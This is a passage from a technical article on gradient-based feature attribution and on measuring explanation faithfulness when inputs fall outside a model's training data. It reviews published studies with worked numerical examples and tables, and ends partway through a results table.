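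The validity condition in the Guide Labs report addresses only part of the problem. Random masking during training teaches a model to handle gaps in the kind of text it was trained on. But if the input is a legal contract in a language that barely appeared in the training data, the model still has not learned to handle the words that remain after masking.

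## What do gradients still tell us far from the training data?

The plain gradient needs no probes, and it gives the model's exact slope at shifted inputs as well as ordinary ones. People go wrong when they infer more than this, for example that the model learned the slope from data.

Suppose a classifier with two features computes the logit $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, a raw score that it turns into a probability using the formula $1/(1+e^{-\text{logit}})$. In training, $x_2$ always stayed between −1 and 1. Then the classifier receives an input with $x_2 = 50$, perhaps because someone changed the units of measurement.

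| | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.1 | 7 |
| Confidence | 0.891 | 0.999 |
| Gradient of the logit | (2, 0.1) | (2, 0.1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0.1) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of the probability | (0.19, 0.01) | (0.0018, 0.00009) |

The gradient of the logit and gradient times input are both correct here. The gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the logit, and it is the same at both inputs. Gradient times input measures how much each term adds to the logit, and $x_2$ now adds 5 of the 7.

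Neither shows how weakly the training data constrained the weight of 0.1. Within the training range, $x_2$ never moved the logit by more than 0.1 in either direction. A model with a weight of −0.1 would have given nearly the same results there, with a probability of 0.870 at (1, 1). At (1, 50), however, its logit is −3 and its probability for the same class is 0.047. A model that stopped responding to $x_2$ outside the training range would match the original on every training example, but at (1, 50) its probability would still be 0.891, with a gradient of (2, 0).

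A score of 5 might prompt someone to check the usual range of $x_2$, but the score would be the same if the training data had included many such values and supported the slope.

### Straight lines beyond the data

The example is linear, but many ordinary neural networks also become linear far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network has finitely many linear regions, each of them convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. A ray from the origin must therefore eventually stay in one region.

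From then on, the logit of class $k$ at the input $\alpha x$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$$

where $v_k$ is the gradient in that last region and $a_k$ is a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the gradient stays the same, but the gaps between the logits of different classes widen in proportion to $\alpha$. With several classes, the classifier computes its probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{f_k}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$, which turns a widening gap into a confidence that approaches 1. Hein and colleagues showed that this happens in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical gradients in the region, which they consider a very weak condition.

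The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because bounded pixel values limit how far an image can be from the training data. It is more relevant to tabular data and sensor readings, where using the wrong unit can multiply a value by a thousand.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which sum bell-shaped functions centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, these functions approach zero, and with $K$ classes the confidence in each approaches $1/K$. The gradient also approaches zero, so a saliency map would at least be faint where there is no training data nearby. In a ReLU network, the gradient stays the same size however far away the input is.

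### Directions in which the data never varied

The training data covered a narrow range of $x_2$, but in some directions data do not vary at all, as with the two thermometers. The three models that make the same predictions on the training data, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $2x_1 - x_2$, have the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). These different gradients affect explanations of ordinary inputs as well as shifted ones.

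*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) assumes that realistic data lie on a $d$-dimensional manifold in a $D$-dimensional input space. Training can fix the model's outputs on the manifold, and hence its slopes along it, but not its slopes in perpendicular directions. Anders and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, someone can choose the perpendicular slopes almost freely without changing any output on the manifold. Since images have far more perpendicular directions than parallel ones, a manipulator can control nearly the whole gradient. After rescaling, the mean squared error between the gradient and any map the manipulator chooses is at most $d/D$. For images with 1,024 pixels on a 10-dimensional manifold, that is about 0.01.

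They illustrate this with a bank that decides on loans by the score $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$. The bank adds a column for taxes, which are always 40% of income, and then adds the following term to the score:

$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes})$$

This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But it changes the gradient for gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look negligible. Anders and colleagues trained copies of several image classifiers to produce heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and a single copy could produce the false heatmaps under the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

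They fix this by projecting the gradient onto the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the manifold at the given input. If $P$ is the projection, the new attribution is $P\,\nabla f(x)$. In the loan example it is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both versions of the score, so gender is prominent again. For the thermometers, the only direction along the data is (1, 1), and all three models get (0.5, 0.5), as they did with conditional replacement. Lin and colleagues call a method strongly implementation invariant if it guarantees equal attributions for models that agree on all realistic inputs. Plain gradients have only the weak form, which covers models that agree on every possible input.

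The projection requires an estimate of the manifold. For simple datasets, Anders and colleagues estimated it from each image's nearest neighbours. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, for the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. The autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

Shifted inputs pose a more basic difficulty because the tangent space exists only at points on the manifold. When one thermometer fails and the input is (1, −1), the obvious substitute is the tangent direction at the closest realistic point, (0, 0). The projected gradient is then (0.5, 0.5) for all three models, although their outputs are 1, −1 and 3. The projection discards (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −1.5). The dot products of these parts with the input are exactly 1, −1 and 3, so the projection removes everything that produced the predictions.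 Projection defends well against manipulated explanations of ordinary inputs, but it can't explain an output that comes from leaving the manifold.

### Different logits, same probabilities

Logit gradients have another weakness that doesn't depend on where the data lie. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. The first example, written with two classes, has logits $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and 0. Subtracting $2x_1$ from both gives $0.1x_2$ and $-2x_1$. The probabilities stay the same at every input, but the gradient of the first class's logit changes from (2, 0.1) to (0, 0.1), so the feature that matters most appears to have no effect.

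Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, drew attention to this because many saliency methods use the gradient of a single logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates it on the image classifier VGG19 with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. After a change of this kind, the logit heatmaps for a photograph with a football highlighted the upper left corner. The heatmaps based on probabilities did not change.

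Explaining the probability therefore solves this problem but creates another for confident predictions. In the table above, the probability gradient is about 107 times smaller at (1, 50) than at (1, 1), because the probability is almost 1. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when the gradients of the training loss are this close to zero, random noise left over from training can easily dominate them. This is likely to happen on shifted inputs where a ReLU network is wrongly confident. The gradient of the difference between two classes' logits avoids both problems. Any function added to both logits cancels, and in the example the gradient is (2, 0.1) at both inputs.

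### Do gradients closer to the data explain better?

Saliency maps often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if training constrains gradients so little. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that a classifier also contains a rough model of what its classes look like. A class's logit can be treated as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of that class. The logit's gradient then points towards images that are more typical of the class under this implied density. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that gradients look sensible when the implied density resembles the real distribution of images.

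To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One was ordinary, one had a density-matching penalty that pulled the implied density towards the data, one had a penalty that pushed it away, and one had a penalty on large gradients. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least for the networks with the density-matching and gradient penalties, and most for the one whose penalty pushed the density away from the data. The density-matching penalty also reduced accuracy on intact images from 78.0% to 72.2%.

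The ordinary network's implied density was higher for noisy images than for real ones, which is a reason to doubt its logit gradients on corrupted inputs.

In a second test, Srinivas and Fleuret used the gradients of all four networks to explain the ordinary network. Gradients from the two better networks identified its unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did, which they take as support for their hypothesis. But a map computed from a different network can hardly reflect what is peculiar to the ordinary one, so part of the gain probably arises because the better networks' gradients highlight where objects usually are in photographs.

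In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured an attribution's closeness to the manifold as the length of its projection onto the tangent space divided by its full length. One test used handwritten digits generated by an autoencoder, so the 10-dimensional manifold was known exactly. A random attribution would score about 0.1. For a normally trained network, the gradient averaged 0.31 and gradient times input averaged 0.40. For an adversarially trained network, which is trained on images altered to cause errors, the gradient averaged 0.68.

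People preferred the maps that were closer to the manifold. Asked which map better highlighted the object in small photographs, participants chose gradient times input 217 times and the plain gradient 36 times. This is strong evidence about plausibility but little evidence about faithfulness, because the participants knew nothing about the model. Bordt and colleagues also used a benchmark that removes the highest-ranked pixels, retrains the classifier and measures how much accuracy it loses. Gradient times input did best among the attribution methods on the digits, but a ranking derived from the tangent space without using the classifier did even better.

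Bordt and colleagues treat closeness to the manifold as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation, because a random direction within the tangent space produces a map that looks structured but has no connection to the model. They also constructed a classifier that makes no test errors although nearly half of its gradients are perpendicular to the manifold, which proves that high accuracy doesn't ensure closeness.

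Later work explained why adversarial training helps. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved that a model's gradient lies close to the manifold exactly when the model is insensitive to small noise pointing off it. For tiny random noise, the off-manifold part accounts for the following share of the squared change in the output:

$$\frac{\|\nabla_\perp f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

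where $\nabla_\perp f$ is the perpendicular part of the gradient. Applied to the averages for the digits, this gives roughly 90% for the normally trained network and 54% for the adversarially trained one.

Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the data manifold is the wrong target. Changing the grass behind a dog keeps a photograph realistic, but a perfect classifier of cats and dogs would ignore the grass. They prove that the gradients of such a classifier follow only the directions that carry information about the class, which they call the signal manifold.

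These results offer limited help with shifted inputs. If a model's output hardly changes under small departures from the data, a slightly shifted input will produce nearly the same output as the nearest ordinary input, and accidental slopes will contribute little to it. But the theorem holds only as the noise shrinks to zero, so it does not cover larger shifts, such as from daytime to night-time photographs.

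### Choosing a path for Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients scores depend on both the baseline and the path from it to the input. Sarpong and Commey list all zeros, the average input, samples from the training data and blurred images among the common baselines. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) showed how arbitrary the choice of baseline can be, using two networks that computed the same function of handwritten digits. One received pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their attributions differed when the baseline was zero, which is black for the first network and white for the second, but agreed when the baseline was a black image for both.

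Integrated Gradients can give misleading attributions even with a consistent baseline. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) show a photograph of black jets in which the method, starting from a black image, assigns the jets little importance. Black pixels do not differ from that baseline, so their attribution is zero.

They also examined the route, using a network that separates two crescents of points in a plane. The network's output was almost flat within each crescent, so points in the same crescent should have received similar scores. But the scores were very different for points where the straight line to the point ran mostly through the steep zone between the crescents. Completeness did not prevent this, because a large positive score for one feature could cancel a large negative score for the other.

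Several methods curve the path so that it stays near realistic data. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) follow curves on a manifold learned by a generative model, and report more intuitive maps and better resistance to attacks on the explanations. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes other methods that build the path with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Like conditional replacement, all these methods rely on a second model, so they carry the same risk on shifted inputs.

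Some recent alternatives don't need the second model, but they also no longer try to stay near the data. Salek and Enguehard choose the path that avoids steep gradients. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) moves the input until the model's prediction is spread evenly over all classes, which removes the need to choose a baseline image. Across six image classifiers, it was clearly better on one measure of quality and competitive on the rest. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over many baselines along the straight line. This is equivalent to giving less weight to gradients near the original baseline, so the method still evaluates the model on the same inputs.

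The most direct evidence that an unrealistic path harms attributions comes from genetics. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) studied a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the model converts each count into a learned list of numbers. Half a copy has no such list, so the straight line passes between the lists, through combinations that no person carries. Niwarthana and colleagues instead moved from a healthy person to the patient in short steps, stopping at the genotypes of real people in the training data.

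Gradients on the straight path were 2.5 times as large on average as those on the path through real people, and varied nearly ten times as much from step to step. The two paths ranked the variants quite differently, with a correlation of 0.41. To see which ranking was more faithful, Niwarthana and colleagues reset the top-ranked variants one after another and tracked the prediction. The area under the resulting curve was 0.39 for the path through real people and 0.48 for the straight path (lower is better). A version of SHAP that drew its replacement values from real genotypes also scored 0.39.

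They also simulated diseases with 30 known causal variants. When the variants interacted and the model was trained on 2,000 people, the new path scored 0.57 for recovering them, compared with 0.31 for the straight line and 0.018 for guessing. When the effects were additive, the two paths scored 0.62 and 0.61. This is consistent with irregular gradients causing the harm, since a model of purely additive effects is unlikely to behave irregularly between genotypes. With only 200 people, close to the 217 in the real study, the scores for interacting variants fell to 0.19 and 0.11. Some of that drop may come from the model failing to learn the effects rather than from the attribution method.

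The path also affects methods that use no gradients. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compared how image classifiers respond to a pair of images as both are gradually revealed. Changing only the order of the reveal raised the total response by nearly 80%, while the part that agreed with the final difference between the predictions barely changed.

A realistic path does not help when the gradient's direction is arbitrary, though. In the thermometer example, every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a realistic input, but Integrated Gradients still gives the three models attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). The data determine the total attribution, because the output at each point on the line is known, but not how it is divided between the two readings.

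When the input itself is shifted, every path to it from a realistic baseline has to leave the data at some point. Niwarthana and colleagues check for this by dividing a person's distance to the nearest genotype in the data by the person's distance to the baseline. In their study, this ratio was 0.32. As it approaches 1, real people's genotypes no longer provide useful intermediate points, and the method's path reverts to a straight line.

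A better path can still reduce the number of features whose scores depend on extrapolation. In the example with $x_2 = 50$, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 50) leaves the training range after 2% of the way, so 1.96 of the 2 points for $x_1$ and 4.9 of the 5 points for $x_2$ come from inputs unlike the training data. A path that first raises $x_1$ to 1 and then moves $x_2$ yields the same scores because the model is linear. But all the credit for $x_1$ now comes from inputs with ordinary values of $x_2$, so only the 4.9 points for $x_2$ still depend on extrapolation.

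## How can faithfulness be measured on shifted inputs, and what do the measurements show?

The thermometer models were easy to check because we could read their formulas. Nobody can do that with a deep network, so researchers test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction moves. These tests use the same kind of probes as occlusion and SHAP, so they can go wrong in the same way as the attributions they check.

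### Removing and restoring features

Suppose an attribution ranks the $N$ features of an input $x$. Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model predicts for $x$. Let $x_{\setminus k}$ be the input with its $k$ highest-ranked features replaced, and $x_{[k]}$ the input with only those $k$ features left. Tests on text usually report two scores:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}_k = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency}_k = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; f(x) - f(x_{[k]})\bigr)$$

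Comprehensiveness is high if removing the top $k$ features sharply lowers the predicted probability, and sufficiency is high if keeping only those features leaves it about the same. This definition of sufficiency comes from *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022). Some other papers reverse the sufficiency scale, so lower is better. Researchers usually average each score over several values of $k$.

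Tests on images more often use deletion and insertion:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x_{\setminus k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x_{[k]})$$

Deletion blanks out the most important regions of the full image first, so a good attribution has a low score. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the most important regions first, so a good attribution has a high score. Comprehensiveness averaged over every $k$ is $f(x)$ minus the deletion score.

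*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear models of four features. Both output 1 at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. Each model's attribution is its list of weights, which is exactly right for a linear model at this input.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) | (0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) |
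| Output after removing the top 1, 2, 3, 4 features | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Deletion | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average comprehensiveness | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Insertion | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both attributions are perfect, yet Q scores better on every measure. Q's output depends mostly on one feature, so removing that feature eliminates most of the output in one step. The scores therefore depend on the model as well as the attribution.

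### Two reasons for a fall

A prediction can change because the probe lacks information or because the model reacts oddly to the probe. To separate the two, let $m_k$ be the model's average output over realistic inputs that share the features still visible in $x_{\setminus k}$. Then

$$f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k}) = \bigl[f(x) - m_k\bigr] + \bigl[m_k - f(x_{\setminus k})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing information, and the second is the effect of the particular replacement. Comprehensiveness measures only their sum. Sufficiency has the same problem, and it is often worse, because a text with 2% of its words left is less like ordinary text than one with 2% missing.

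In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much a network's reaction to the way input is removed can outweigh the effect of losing the information in it. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to classify breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or lesion-free. They computed deletion scores using several ways of removing a patch. One replaced the patch with a black value darker than anything in the scans. Another, attention masking, blocked the network from using the patch.

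| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random attribution | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Best attribution method | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, choosing regions at random did almost as well as the best method, but with attention masking, the same attributions did much better than random ones. The black-patch result therefore doesn't show that the attributions were poor. The patches probably reduced the model's confidence wherever they were, which left little room for a good ranking to do better. These tests used ordinary scans, and the model was only 57% accurate, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger classifiers.

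The size of a change in prediction is also a poor indicator of its cause. *DECAF*, the study of gradually revealed images, compared cases in which predictions moved by nearly the same amount for different reasons: the final effect was real, it reversed along the way, or it vanished once the images were complete. The size of the change alone identified the behaviour in 35.0% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing. A breakdown that also used the direction of the change and the final prediction identified it in 96.4%.

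The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution method that scores higher than leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics.

### What changes when the input is already shifted

On a shifted input, $m_k$ may not exist. If it doesn't, we cannot separate the two causes, even in principle, until we decide what realistic shifted inputs look like.

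Comprehensiveness also depends on the model's starting confidence. Suppose $x_1$ is removed from the earlier classifier, with logit $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, by setting it to 0. At the ordinary input (1, 1), the probability falls from 0.891 to 0.525, so the comprehensiveness is 0.37. At the shifted input (1, 50), the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.993, so the comprehensiveness is only 0.006. In both cases $x_1$ contributes exactly 2 to the logit. The score is about 60 times smaller at the shifted input only because the model is already so confident there that subtracting 2 from the logit barely changes the probability.

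Chrysostomou and Aletras try to allow for such differences by dividing by the fall that a completely blank input $x_0$ would cause:

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness}_k = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})\bigr)}{f(x) - f(x_0)}$$

This can push the scores in the opposite direction. Suppose the model gives the blank input a probability of 0.50. On an ordinary review, removing the top words lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.86, so the score is 0.09/0.45 = 0.20. On an unfamiliar review, the probability falls by the same amount, from 0.70 to 0.61, but the score is 0.09/0.20 = 0.45. A model that is less confident on shifted inputs can thus appear to have more faithful explanations there.

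### The replacement value can decide the winner

Comparing several attributions of one model on one input avoids these differences in starting confidence. Researchers still have to choose a replacement value, and Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that this choice can decide which method ranks first. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using the ResNet50 image classifier. The ranking changed substantially depending on whether they replaced pixels with zeros, noise, a local average or one of several other baselines.

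They also proved that in linear models, which methods get the best deletion score depends on how features are removed. If removal means setting a feature to zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are among the best possible methods. If it means adding uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, are best.

Two faithfulness tests can disagree about which feature matters more. For example, let $f = x_1 + 3x_2$ and let the input be (5, 1). Zeroing each feature in turn changes the output by 5 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output three times as much for $x_2$, so $x_2$ matters more. Gradient times input gives (5, 3), which matches the zeroing test, and the plain gradient gives (1, 3), which matches the noise test. Both methods describe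 the model correctly, but they measure different things. This supports a criticism mentioned in Edin and colleagues' review of earlier work, that a faithfulness test is itself a kind of attribution method, so a high score may only show that two methods are similar.

Insertion's rankings barely depended on the baseline, an apparent advantage over deletion, but Picard and colleagues found that on average 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. They measured how unusual each intermediate image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion starts from a blank image, so it favours methods that restore a recognisable picture in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly ordinary.

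Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information without making the image strange, but among those they tested, the ones that removed more information also made the image stranger. Filling gaps with a generative model doesn't solve this. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generator replaces the snow with more snow, so the evidence remains. They instead search for an image that leaves the model's last internal layer at zero. This improved the trade-off, but the search has to be repeated for each model.

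Deletion also loses its advantage on shifted inputs. The images in its early steps are fairly ordinary only because they are close to an ordinary photograph. If the model was trained only on daylight photographs and the input shows a street at night, the image at every step is unlike the training data, even before any pixels are removed.

### Repairs and their limits

#### Retraining after removal

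In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which measures how much accuracy a new model loses when it is trained without the top-ranked pixels. Retraining makes the gaps familiar to the new model, but the test then measures that model instead of the one being explained. For example, thermometer model A uses only the first reading. If we remove that reading everywhere and retrain, the new model can use the second reading and do just as well. ROAR would then wrongly score the first reading as unimportant to A.

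*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes a further flaw that others had found. The pattern of removed pixels can reveal the class, for example when the removed region is shaped like a bird.

Retraining has a more basic drawback for shifted inputs because it needs labelled examples of the new kind, and once the model has trained on them, they are no longer shifted. Chrysostomou and Aletras left ROAR out because they wanted to test models on new domains without retraining.

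#### Random gaps in training

F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random gaps, much as Hase and colleagues did with masked words. All the attributions share this one copy, so the gaps cannot reveal which features a particular attribution highlighted. The test then removes a random sample of the top-ranked features and measures the loss of accuracy, never removing more of the input than the gaps covered in fine-tuning. If those gaps covered at most a share $\beta$ of the $N$ features, and the attribution highlights $s$ features, the test removes at most a fraction $\beta N/s$ of the highlighted features.

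To check the method, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to attributions from established methods. They assumed that more noise made an attribution worse, so they could rank the attributions in advance. For two sets of heatmaps on CIFAR100, they compared this ranking with the one each test produced, on a scale from −1 (full agreement) to 1 (complete reversal).

| Test | Grad-CAM heatmaps | SmoothGrad Squared heatmaps |
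|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.81 | −0.68 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | −0.66 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

For the Grad-CAM heatmaps, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the noisier versions above the cleaner ones. F-Fidelity did clearly better, though it was far from perfect, and it is probably the most useful of these repairs for ordinary inputs. But its fine-tuned copy of the model has learned to handle gaps only in ordinary training data, so it may not handle gaps in shifted inputs. The published formula also counts correct answers, so it needs labels for the test inputs. The fine-tuned copy may extrapolate differently from the deployed model, which matters most where neither had training data.

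#### Rescaling the score

Edin and colleagues keep the deployed model and change the scale. Their remedy finds the lowest and highest average comprehensiveness that any ranking of the features could achieve for a given model and input, and reports the position in between:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

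Perfect attributions for models P and Q then both score 1, as they should. The limits can differ greatly between models. In another small example, the best possible ranking for one model scores 0.60, while the worst possible ranking for a second model scores 0.65. When real language models classified short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is excellent for the first but poor for the second.

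Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds an order step by step and keeps only the most promising candidates. For BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, a text of 512 word pieces took about ten minutes. One news dataset needed a beam of 1,000 candidates, although 5 were enough elsewhere.

Rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model. It should help with shifted inputs too, since the limits also vary from input to input. However, it doesn't deal with strange probes, because the search still masks words, and the masking order that produces the largest fall may also produce the oddest texts.

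For text, a generator can also write the replacement. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* found that masking words, erasing them or blocking attention gave quite different rankings of attribution methods than generated replacements did. But a generator trained on ordinary text may do worse on the shifted text where the test is needed.

#### Known answers

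Researchers can avoid removing features by building data in which they know which features are relevant. They often train a network on such data and check whether the attribution highlights those features. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that this training doesn't guarantee that the network uses those features and no others. An attribution could therefore score poorly for correctly showing that the network learned something else. For example, some models in *DECAF*, discussed earlier, were trained on data in which an effect reversed, but learned to suppress the effect instead.

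Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand, so they know what it computes. This approach also works for shifted inputs, because the function is known for every input. The thermometer tables are tests of this kind. If an attribution method fails such a test, there is good reason to doubt it elsewhere. But passing is only weak evidence that the method is faithful on a trained network, because nobody designed how that network behaves far from its training data.

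### Reviews from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras measured faithfulness on ordinary and shifted text with the same models. They used six sets of reviews: sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They trained a BERT model on each set to recognise sentiment, then tested it, without retraining, on that set and two others. This gave 12 pairs of a model and an unfamiliar domain.

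They compared five attribution methods. Three were gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The other two used attention weights, with which the network combines information from different words. One used the weights directly, and the other, scaled attention, multiplied them by their gradients. They averaged the normalised scores over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and ran the same tests on a random attribution.

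They expected the explanations to become less faithful as the models became less accurate. Instead, the scores often rose. These are the results for the model trained on Yelp:

| | Yelp | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification score (F1) | 96.9 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| Comprehensiveness, DeepLift | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Comprehensiveness, random | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| *Margin over random* | *0.04* | *0.04* | *0.04* |
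| Sufficiency, scaled attention | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Sufficiency, random | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| *Margin over random* | *0.09* | *0.04* | *0.16* |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose by about a third on SST and by more on IMDB, but the random attribution gained just as much, because removing any words had a larger effect on the unfamiliar reviews. Scaled attention's sufficiency improved from 0.32 to 0.45 on SST, but its margin over random fell by more than half. On IMDB its sufficiency hardly changed, but the margin nearly doubled because random words had become less sufficient.

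The other models show the same pattern for comprehensiveness. The following table shows how often each method's score and its margin over random changed across the 12 combinations. It uses the published scores, which have two decimals, so the smallest changes mean little.

| Method | Score rose | Margin rose | Margin fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Attention | 10 | 6 | 5 |
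| DeepLift | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 3 | 6 |

Raw comprehensiveness rose in 41 of the 60 cases, but the margin rose in only 21 and fell in 31. DeepLift's three gains only brought it from below random to no better than random. These results show no sign of a general improvement on shifted text, and for the gradient-based methods they point more toward a modest decline.

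Scaled attention beat random on both measures in every domain, shifted or not, and usually by a wide margin. Some other methods did not. For example, when the model trained on musical instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.27 for random words, 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention.

Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method on a new domain only if it beats a random attribution there, and trusting it more the larger its margin over random. The comparison with random is clearly worthwhile, since it takes little effort and would have exposed most of the false improvements. It is harder to justify treating the margin as a measure of how faithful the method is.

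### Is subtracting the random score enough?

Subtracting the score of a random attribution cancels out the effect of strange probes if they lower the prediction by the same amount whichever words are missing. But the test removes particular words for a real attribution and a mix of words for a random one, and removing "delicious" and "terrible" may leave an odder text than removing "the" and "of". If it does, part of the margin between the two scores still comes from the strangeness of the text.

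The margin also depends on the model. For both P and Q, a random ranking has an average comprehensiveness of 0.625, so perfect attributions have margins of 0.125 for P and 0.275 for Q. If a model relies on a few words in familiar reviews and on many in unfamiliar ones, its margin can halve even when the attributions stay equally faithful. This could explain the fall from 0.09 to 0.04 for scaled attention on SST, or faithfulness could really have declined; the published scores are not enough to tell which. Edin and colleagues list this study among eleven whose conclusions their finding puts in doubt.

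Dividing by the random score instead of subtracting it can change the conclusion, and neither calculation is obviously right. For the Yelp model, DeepLift's comprehensiveness exceeded the random score by 0.04 in all three domains, which suggests no change. But the ratio of the two scores fell from 1.33 on Yelp to 1.24 on SST and 1.21 on IMDB, which suggests a decline.

A better measure would combine the two yardsticks and report how far an attribution gets from the random score to the best possible one:

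$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{random}}$$

P and Q both score 1 on this scale. Finding the upper limit takes a lot of computation, and strange probes still affect all three quantities, but the scale would at least distinguish a worse attribution from a change in what the model relies on.

Random attribution is also a weak baseline. In a sentiment task, a fixed list of emotional words, made without using the model, would probably beat it for almost any competent model. A stricter control is a different model's attribution for the same text. If that attribution scores as well as the model's own, the score reflects which words matter for the task in general, not how this model used them.

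Chrysostomou and Aletras tried another check. They trained a second classifier on only the words that an attribution selected, expecting more faithful attributions to produce more accurate classifiers. Across all models and domains, they found only four significant correlations between this accuracy and the faithfulness scores. For the Yelp model on SST, the correlation was −0.67 for both measures. Each correlation was calculated from a handful of attribution methods, so this is weak evidence. The check also has the same flaw as ROAR. The second thermometer reading predicts model A's output perfectly on ordinary data, so a classifier given only that reading would do very well, even though A never uses it.

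### Later tests

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, ran the closest follow-up. The shift was in time instead of subject: they trained BERT on older texts and tested it on texts from the same period and on newer ones. They used eight attribution methods and six datasets of news topics, fact-checks and reviews. They reported each score as a ratio to the random score, so 1 means no better than chance. These are the results for scaled attention, from the same period to the newest texts:

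| Dataset | F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1 → 85.5 | 2.95 → 3.08 | 1.51 → 1.49 |
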